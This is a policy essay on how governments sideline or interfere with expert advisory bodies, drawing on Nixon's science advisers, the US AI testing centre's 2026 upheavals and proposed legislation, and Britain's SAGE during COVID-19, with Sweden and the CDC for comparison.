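Because the testers work for the government, a minister who dislikes a finding has easier options than a lab, which would have to persuade or pressure them. The minister can replace the people in charge, cut the budget, stop publication, make the staff report to someone else, or decide without consulting the testers, all without anyone falsifying a result. Governments also do these things for good reasons, such as saving money or keeping secrets, so it is worth comparing the stated reason with what the government did.

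### Three American bodies

President Nixon inherited the science advisory committee that Eisenhower had brought into the White House after Sputnik. In 1969 a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin, a committee member, advised against government funding for a supersonic airliner. Nixon went ahead anyway, and in 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft. Congress ended the funding in 1971. Other committee scientists publicly opposed the administration's plans for missile defence. In January 1973, after his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of all the committee's members and abolished the White House science office, passing its duties to the head of the National Science Foundation.

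Nixon said he wanted a smaller presidential office and that the foundation had matured enough to take over. Critics thought he was punishing disloyalty. The same plan also abolished offices for space policy and emergency preparedness, which gives his explanation some support, but both motives may have played a part. Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976. The office still exists, but the law didn't stop President Trump from leaving it without a director for almost two years in his first term.

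The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, had protections that Nixon's advisers lacked. It was established by law, its director served a six-year term, and its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1994, Republicans won control of Congress after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. They ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Its opponents argued that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Its supporters, who included some Republicans, thought the saving was trivial, and some suspected revenge for the office's doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. The complaint about speed was fair, since a major study could take more than a year, but it was a better reason to reform the office than to close it.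 Congress never repealed the law, so the office still legally exists but has no staff or funding.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. His main reasons were that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust, and that the previous administration had appointed every member, so the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Medical associations replied that the dismissals would destroy trust. Several of the replacements had criticised vaccines.

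The first reason is poorly supported. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found later that year that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The second reason is better, because voters who change the government can reasonably expect some change in its advisers. But Kennedy could have appointed new people as terms ended. Staggered terms let each administration choose some of the members without replacing them all.

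The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job that August after less than a month. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a White House spokesman as saying she was not "aligned with" the president's agenda, while her lawyers said she had stood up for science. Monarez later told senators that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, but Kennedy denied this. Her Senate confirmation, only weeks before the dismissal, gave her little protection.

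### The American testing centre from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Congress had not established it in law, so the next administration was free to change it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A new government may set new priorities. The centre continued to test models under its new name.

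In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job. A Commerce official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a Washington Post account repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

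One version of this objection is reasonable, because Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But recusal could have dealt with that conflict, and the reported objection did not extend to OpenAI. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

In early May the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had preferred rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation.

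President Trump issued an executive order on classified tests of hacking ability on 2 June. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave another group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

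The pause was only partial. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 8 July and published its findings. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. In late 2024, under its original name, the American institute had also published test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One innocent explanation for treating the two countries' models differently is that a report on an American lab's model may draw on confidential access. But if the administration releases findings only about foreign models, Americans won't see its findings on the models they use most.

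Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes no reason from Fall, but reports that a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In its April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, the department had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST three weeks earlier, became acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November.

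Members of Congress from both parties asked questions. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd supported a role for the NSA in testing, but wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick to justify the two directors' departures, the deleted web page and the halt to publication. (Khanna's letter treats Fall's resignation as another White House removal, which is not how Commerce described it.)

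Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in the AI Action Plan. If officials had only wanted to protect American companies, they would have had no reason to stop publishing those findings. General caution about publication, or disorganisation, would explain the change better.

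In autumn the centre became CAISSI, its third name in three years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, then reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science council and to his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

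### Reporting to the White House

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second view deserves more weight than critics usually give it. When the centre reported only through Commerce, its tests had little effect on the decisions about Anthropic's models. Kratsios, one sympathiser in the White House, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. In Britain, AISI belongs to the prime minister's department and still publishes alarming results. There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed any of the American centre's findings.

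But White House officials also stopped the reports in June. Because the new reporting line is informal, staff may not know whose instructions to follow when Commerce and the White House disagree, and Congress can't easily find out who gave an order. A formal line would be better. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would include the centre's director in any White House interagency process on AI policy. It would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. The centre would stay in NIST, so it would gain most of the benefits of being close to the White House without having a second, unofficial boss.

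### A basis in law

A body has a statutory footing when a law sets its duties and powers, so that ministers alone cannot remove them. FedScoop noted in June that the American centre had no formal authorisation from Congress. Transformer argues that authorisation would help to protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it. The record from 1973 and 1995 supports the narrower claim that a law makes it harder for a president to close a body but does not stop a legislature from withholding its funding. How well a law protects a body also depends heavily on the law's details.

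The bill furthest along in 2026 is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A more ambitious discussion draft, the Great American AI Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, because it would let the centre make rules for safety audits. But the draft would also override many state AI laws for three years. Bullock thinks this provision makes the draft harmful overall, and Transformer reports that it all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

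| | CAISSI now | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | None of its own | Yes, but only for five years | Yes |
| Home | NIST, in Commerce | NIST, in Commerce | Commerce, outside NIST |
| Who appoints the director | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST | Commerce secretary |
| Annual funding | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Up to $20 million, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Up to $100 million, fiscal 2027 to 2029 |
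| Power to make rules | None | None | Yes, on audits and transparency |

The first bill would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. The House Science Committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Its "Optional publication" section lets the director release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". That might make a White House order look improper, but a director who refused it could still lose the job. The bill would settle the centre's existence, name and official home, which is useful but falls well short of making it independent.

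The draft Great American AI Act has a similar weakness. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the Commerce secretary would appoint the director, and Bullock points out that Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock would still like a law of this kind, with narrower limits on the states, so that a future government could use the powers if it wanted to. That seems sensible, as long as nobody assumes the powers would protect advice from political interference.

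Two other efforts are under way in the Senate. A bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would formally establish the centre (Office of Senator Young, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting another safety bill, whose text was not yet public. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December 2026.

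Britain has promised more but done no better. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records the government's January 2025 commitment to put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated purpose was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers and support international coordination, so the law might not have protected it from ministers. That July, a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark, a junior technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, but did not mention the institute.

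Almost two years after the promise, AISI still has no law of its own, so Andy Burnham was able to move it into his own office in July 2026 without a vote in Parliament. The move may well be good for AISI, but another prime minister could break it up just as quickly.

### Terms, publication and money

A fixed term protects a director only if something also limits dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. American courts have also narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal. A weaker safeguard is to require the president to explain a dismissal. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, one of the officials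 who audit federal agencies from within. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Under British law, the chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility. Parliament could give one of its committees the same veto over the appointment and dismissal of AISI's director. The veto would make a poor director harder to remove, so the law should list incompetence and misconduct as grounds for dismissal and exclude disagreement with AISI's findings.

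Staff need some protection too, because a secure director can't do much if testers are afraid to report what they find. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* reports that an executive order in June 2026 removed civil service protections from around 8,000 American federal workers, making them much easier to fire. The administration said this would increase accountability and deal quickly with poor performance. Both are proper aims, but testers need to know that reporting that a favoured company's model is dangerous will not count as poor performance.

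A duty to publish would have helped most against the June halt, because officials would have had to claim a legal exemption. The public learned of the halt only because somebody told a newspaper. The exemption should cover methods that would help an attacker, but it should rarely cover a report's conclusions. AISI's report on Zero Energy, for example, states that two models broke into a hardened network but does not explain how to repeat the attack.

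Another weakness of the House bill is that it would forbid the centre to publish any information from a company without the company's consent. A lab should be able to protect the details of its model, but a broad reading of this clause would also let it block publication of test results based on access it had provided. Congress could fix this by stating that the centre owns its findings.

If a duty to publish covers every finding, testers may write blandly or avoid questions with awkward answers. They also need to be free to get early results wrong. The duty should therefore cover finished evaluations but not drafts or working papers.

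Multi-year budgets protect a body from a sudden cut after an unwelcome report. They are easier to arrange in Britain, where the Treasury can set departmental budgets for several years. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for six fiscal years, although the bill would expire after five. Congress would still have to provide the money each year and could provide none, as with the Office of Technology Assessment. Even a firm multi-year budget may be too small by its third year if testing becomes more expensive, so it works best as a minimum that the legislature can add to.

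### A home outside the trade department

A department that promotes an industry has a reason to play down the industry's dangers. The United States accepted this argument for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. After the BSE disaster, Britain moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 with no minister in charge and a legal power to publish its advice. Parliament could copy much of any law for AISI from the one that set up this agency.

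The case for moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department is less clear. The department promotes American technology, and it removed the web page about the testing agreements. But the two most serious acts of interference, Burns's removal and the publication halt, reportedly came from the White House. Moving the centre to the Energy Department would not have prevented either, because the energy secretary also answers to the president. A move would also take months, and the centre might lose some of its few experienced staff. Congress would do better to set rules on publication and dismissal first.

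### Reporting to the legislature

Government testers can also report to the legislature. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to two congressional committees on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that may affect national security. But the Commerce secretary would send the report, so a secretary who had blocked a finding could leave it out. The centre's director should send the report directly to the committees and list every evaluation from that year, including those that nobody outside government has seen.

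A legislature can also be hostile to the advisers it oversees, as Congress was when it defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Reporting to both the executive and the legislature is safer than depending on either alone, because it is harder for one to suppress a finding that the other already has.

Governments can also bypass a well-protected body. In September 2022 the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, although the office had offered to prepare one. The office's protections were intact, but the government did not have to consult it. The pound fell sharply and the chancellor lost his job within weeks. In 2024 Parliament gave the office the right to publish its own assessment if the government announces very large tax or spending measures without requesting one. AISI could have a similar right when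 ministers approve, restrict or buy a frontier model without seeking its view. Ministers would still be free to reject its advice.

### Who supervises the experts?

Each of these protections also makes it harder to correct a testing body that does its job badly. Its staff might choose subjects that interest them over subjects the country needs studied, exaggerate a danger to get a bigger budget, or ignore people they find tiresome. The worry about unaccountable experts is old, and Nixon's staff had some reason to resent advisers who wanted the president's confidence while campaigning against his policies. A president can fairly expect loyalty from a personal adviser, but testers owe the government accurate measurements, which should be the same whoever is in office.

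AISI gave Parliament a small reason for concern in 2026, when it left a meeting request from the Business and Trade Committee unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee had made the request in July, seeking evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI eventually proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that Parliament did not expect public institutions to work with it in this way, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

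The delay was probably unintentional, given AISI's upheavals that summer. But no law required it to reply, and the committee could do little except complain. If AISI wants Parliament to protect it from ministers, it has to answer Parliament promptly. If AISI gets a statutory footing, the law should require its director to answer a committee's request within, say, ten working days and to appear in public at least twice a year. A few members with access to secret material could question the director in private about results that AISI has withheld.

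An official body can be held accountable for its mistakes and remain independent. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally made its forecast available online before the chancellor delivered the budget. It published an investigation within a week, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the day it was published. Ministers gained no new control over the forecasts as a result.

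## What went wrong with scientific advice during COVID-19

When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had world-class epidemiologists, a chief scientific adviser with access to the prime minister and a procedure for bringing in outside experts quickly. It still locked down too late in spring 2020, and again that autumn. *Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic* (Thomas, 2024) puts UK deaths involving Covid at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023.

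A public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a retired judge, reported on preparedness in July 2024 and on decision-making in November 2025. Some of the failures it documents were scientists' mistakes about the epidemic. Others came from the system for turning ministers' questions into scientific work and reporting the answers back. In other cases, politicians made poor decisions despite good advice, a problem that better data won't fix.

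### How SAGE worked

The government's chief scientific adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and chooses its experts. An official explainer, *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), describes SAGE's job as giving coordinated advice to COBR, the meetings where ministers and officials manage a national crisis, and putting uncertain evidence into plain language.

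Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on COVID-19 for 22 January 2020. He chaired every meeting, with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, as co-chair. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) reports 105 meetings by February 2022 and more than 350 contributing scientists. Governments had mostly used SAGE for short emergencies, and it was not designed to run for two years.

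Specialist groups did much of the analysis. A modelling group, SPI-M-O, compared several universities' forecasts of the epidemic, and a behavioural group, SPI-B, advised on how people might respond to restrictions. A separate standing committee, NERVTAG, assessed the risk from new respiratory viruses. Scientists debated the groups' papers at SAGE while observers from government departments listened. SAGE's secretariat then wrote the minutes as a single consensus statement, the two chairs approved them, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister.

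The consensus rule came from a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which called for ministers to get one rounded statement of the science. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that the rule caused a delay of two days at most. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, thought that a prime minister who received a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. Churchill had relied on Lindemann in much the same way.

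SAGE did not set policy or weigh the economic costs of restrictions, and it had little say over public messages. The behavioural group's predecessor had "communications" in its name, but the government dropped the word when it set up the new group in February 2020 because it regarded communications as an operational matter.

### Planning for the wrong disease

Britain's 2011 pandemic plan was for influenza. It largely assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so planners concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths, and gave little thought to stopping transmission. Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as Ireland (2024) reports in *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*.

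Influenza was a reasonable first guess for the next pandemic, since it had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But coronaviruses had caused SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, and South Korea greatly expanded its testing capacity after a MERS outbreak in 2015. Britain had no standing capacity for mass testing and contact tracing. Public Health England, the agency that would have run such a programme, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace.

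The inquiry partly blamed groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in 1972 for what happens when members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop questioning their shared assumptions. The charge is convincing because the assumption about influenza lasted for nearly a decade, through several exercises and two outbreaks of other diseases abroad. Agreement alone would not prove groupthink, because experts also agree when the evidence is strong. The inquiry found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough.

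The failure was mainly in the advice system. Many virologists knew that a coronavirus might cause a pandemic, but nobody in the planning process was responsible for asking what the country would do if one did.

### Doubling times in March 2020

The scientists' most serious mistake in the first weeks concerned speed. An epidemic's doubling time is the number of days it takes for infections to double. If it stays constant at *T* days, the number of infections after *t* days is

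*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × 2^(*t*/*T*)

SAGE's minutes for 16 March 2020 record an estimate that UK cases might be doubling every five to six days. Four days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gave a range of three to five days for cases in intensive care. Over 15 days, a three-day doubling time produces five doublings, compared with three for a five-day doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 15 days |
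|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 8 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 13 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 32 times |

The error matters even more because restrictions take time to work. SPI-M-O expected a delay of two to three weeks before any measure affected admissions to intensive care. Suppose hospitals can cope with eight times as many patients as they have today, and the government imposes a measure today that takes two weeks to work. If patient numbers double every five days, hospitals fill up in 15 days, one day after the measure takes effect. If they double every three days, hospitals fill up in nine days, five days before it does. By 20 March the modellers thought it very likely that London would run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day.

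The early estimates were poor because the data were poor. Britain was testing few people, and on 12 March it stopped testing most of those with mild symptoms. SAGE noted the next day that figures were reaching its modellers five to seven days late. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) later calculated that the country was reporting fewer than 1% of infections. LSHTM's *100,000 infections every day* estimated that there were close to 100,000 new infections a day in the week before lockdown, and that another week of unchecked growth could have raised this to half a million, equivalent to doubling every three days. On 23 March, the day the prime minister announced the lockdown, SAGE was still asking officials to review how to find the true infection rate and report back the following week, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020).

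It's not entirely clear when the advisers realised their mistake. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the modellers had seen the doubling time fall to three days in the middle of March, and that SAGE then advised the government to bring in the remaining measures as soon as possible. The blog julesandjames (2023) collects several statements that date the correction to the weekend of 14 and 15 March. But the minutes for the Monday after that weekend still say five to six days. Either the minutes left out the most important number of the month, or the advisers corrected it later than they remembered. (One statement that the blog quotes blames an "under-estimation" of the doubling time. In fact the estimate was too long, and people get this backwards easily.)

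### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett concluded that the mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The figure comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which estimated that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths by 48%.

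In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry had presented this result. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* singled out the executive summary's statement that modelling "has established" the reduction. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions, including those on the timing of lockdowns. The wording was still awkward because the inquiry had criticised others for failing to convey the uncertainty in scientific advice.

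Other critics reject the estimate itself. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, attacked it. Simon Wood, an Edinburgh statistician, had already disputed an earlier claim of 20,000 lives in The Spectator. His analysis found that infections in Sweden, which did not lock down, started to fall only a day or two after those in Britain. He also objected that the Imperial model treated Sweden's last restriction in March, the closure of colleges and upper secondary schools, as a lockdown. If infections can fall without a lockdown, a model that attributes the fall to lockdown will overestimate how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.

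The estimate is less extreme than it may look. A 48% cut means that a week's delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9, whereas unchecked growth would have multiplied infections by between 2.6 and 5. So the modelling seems to allow for much slower growth in that week, presumably because the government had advised people on 16 March to avoid social contact and many of them did. The dispute is about how much growth had slowed. Pagel, in *We are learning the wrong lessons from lockdown*, defends the lockdown by pointing out that England had over 1,000 hospital admissions a day by 23 March, a number that had been doubling every four days. Those figures show how alarming things looked at the time, but not how much growth had slowed by then, because people usually reach hospital a week or more after infection.

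Wood's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the law alone turned the epidemic around, but it does not show that the delay was harmless. If voluntary measures had turned it around, introducing them a week earlier would also have saved many lives, and the inquiry thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The week's delay probably caused thousands of deaths at least, though the number is very uncertain.

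### Who advised, and on what

Hallett judged that SAGE worked well overall and did not need fundamental change. Most of the faults she found lay in how people joined it, what the government asked of it, and what happened to its answers.

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of experts with SAGE's secretariat, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick people who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol who took part in the modelling group, said that Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it, which he thought made its advice less robust. But Whitty warned that a group that tried to represent everybody would have had less time to argue about the science. Most members were unpaid and kept their university jobs, so only people who could spare the time could contribute much.

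The chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, Ian Young, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Northern Ireland did not have its own advisory group until 27 April, after he had returned and set one up.

Departments asked the modelling group to compare very specific policies that could not be distinguished on the available evidence. Some of the questions to the behavioural group were vague. Other requests went straight to a subgroup, with deadlines that one chair called "almost impossible". The government improved the process in the summer of 2020 by having officials sort and track requests.

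The most damaging gap was that nobody asked ministers early enough what they were trying to achieve and what they would rule out. Ministers had not said, so the scientists guessed. John Edmunds, one of the leading modellers, told the inquiry that his group had been slow to model a lockdown in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The Southwood working party on BSE had made a similar guess about what the agriculture ministry would accept. When advisers guess in this way, ministers do not see the evidence on options the advisers assume they would reject.

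The consensus minutes left out minority views and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on the modelling group, argued that giving ministers a single view steers them towards a particular policy. Vallance and Whitty did describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, but only the people in the room heard it. Hallett thought recording every opinion would have taken too long in a crisis. She recommended that future minutes record the group's confidence and the reasons for any uncertainty, and set out a range of options.

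The scientists heard little back about their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty did not tell SAGE what ministers had discussed, which protected the scientists from pressure but kept them from learning which of their papers had been useful.

#### The missing economists

The government had no equivalent of SAGE for economics. The Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy, and its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the inquiry that nobody could meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown. She had a point, since the cost depends on how people would have behaved without one, and frightened people stop going to restaurants whatever the law says. But ministers still had to decide, and they did so without a full comparison of the economy with and without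 a lockdown. In September 2020 a Treasury briefing called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic", without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. A month later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but decided the Treasury had enough expertise of its own. Hallett called this confidence misplaced. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, had found what she called very substantial flaws in one Treasury model. She did not trust the department to adapt a simple epidemic model that others had built for it.

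Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that officials and others tended to present statistics in ways that exaggerated the risk from the virus and understated the risks of the measures against it. This is plausible even if one doesn't accept their whole case, because hundreds of scientists were studying the infection and far fewer people were studying the harm the response could do.

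### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase wrongly implied that science could settle policy and that all scientists agreed. Scientists could estimate how many people would die under a given policy, but their evidence could not determine how many deaths would justify closing schools. Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the phrase's limits after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February, but his ministers kept using it for weeks.

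At first the public could not check what scientific advice the government was getting. By custom, SAGE's minutes stayed private until an emergency was over. The government published the first SAGE papers on 20 March, the names of participants on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May, more than four months after the first meeting. Meanwhile David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, largely because of the secrecy. Vallance started the process that led to publication, and later agreed that SAGE's work should have been published from the beginning.

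The slogan also made scientists look responsible for decisions they had not made. Some of them received death threats, and Whitty needed police protection for nine months. Hallett thought that failing to separate advice from policy clearly might have contributed to the abuse. Publishing advisers' names can also expose them to abuse, and some of those scientists may refuse to advise next time.

Many ministers struggled to understand the advice. Vallance wrote in his diary on 22 July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Ministers also confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions. That autumn the government used worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. When the worst case did not occur, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers as if they had predicted it.

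Better explanation would not have fixed everything. By autumn 2020 the country had far more data, and SAGE advised ministers on 21 September to consider a circuit breaker. The day before, Johnson had heard from scientists who opposed such measures, including Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Seeking a second opinion was reasonable, but the government then chose restrictions that the inquiry called weak, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thinks a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented that lockdown. In March the government could partly blame late and faulty data, but politicians were mostly responsible for what went wrong in the autumn. The inquiry also found that a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government made advice and decisions worse (Markson, 2025, *Covid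 Inquiry*).

### Sweden and the United States

Sweden gave much more authority to one expert body, the Public Health Agency. By law, ministers can't tell an agency how to decide an individual case, and by custom they defer to agencies on technical questions. The agency, with Tegnell as its public face, largely set the country's strategy. It relied mainly on voluntary advice and kept schools open for younger children.

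Sweden's government appointed a Corona Commission under a former judge, Mats Melin, which published its final report in February 2022. The commission thought that relying on voluntary measures had been fundamentally right, and that Swedes had kept more of their freedom than people elsewhere. But it found that the country should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. It also criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency, whose assessments were ultimately the responsibility of one person, its director-general. The commission held that this arrangement was not good enough in a serious crisis.

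Sweden had far more deaths per head in the first wave than Norway or Finland, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe, so its results do not show which system was better. The commission was right to judge the arrangement separately from the outcome, because a government with only one adviser can get good advice by luck, and ministers who hear from one agency have no way to notice when it is wrong.

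In the United States the first failure was technical. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent its own test for the virus to state laboratories in early February 2020, and within days many of them found it unreliable. Federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. By then the CDC had tested only a few hundred patients, while the virus was spreading undetected in several states. Any laboratory can make a faulty test, but this one led to a national failure because the country had no other source of tests.

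Political conflict then disrupted the CDC's advice to the public. On 25 February a senior CDC official, Nancy Messonnier, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell, President Trump was furious, and the agency soon stopped its regular briefings. In August the CDC's website began to say that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after contact with an infected person. The New York Times reported that the health department had posted this advice over the objections of the agency's scientists. The CDC reversed it in September, but readers now had reason to doubt that the agency's guidance came from its scientists.

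British ministers used their scientists' advice to shield themselves from blame, while American officials overruled their scientists but still issued the result under the scientists' agency's name. Both practices made it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision.

### What worked, and why

Britain's best scientific decision of the pandemic was probably to test drugs in a large randomized trial. Peter Horby, who also chaired NERVTAG, and Martin Landray, a fellow Oxford professor, set up the RECOVERY trial in March 2020, and the first patient joined on the 19th. Doctors in about 175 hospitals invited patients to take part, and a computer randomly assigned each participant to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. The researchers kept the paperwork very short and took much of the follow-up data from existing health records.

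In June the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who were not, so it prevented about one death for every eight patients treated. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug President Trump had promoted, did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

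The RECOVERY trial addressed a question that data could answer, using a research network that already existed throughout the National Health Service. The UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients instead of trying unproven drugs on their own. Ministers did not have to weigh the result against anything else, because the drug was cheap and saved lives.

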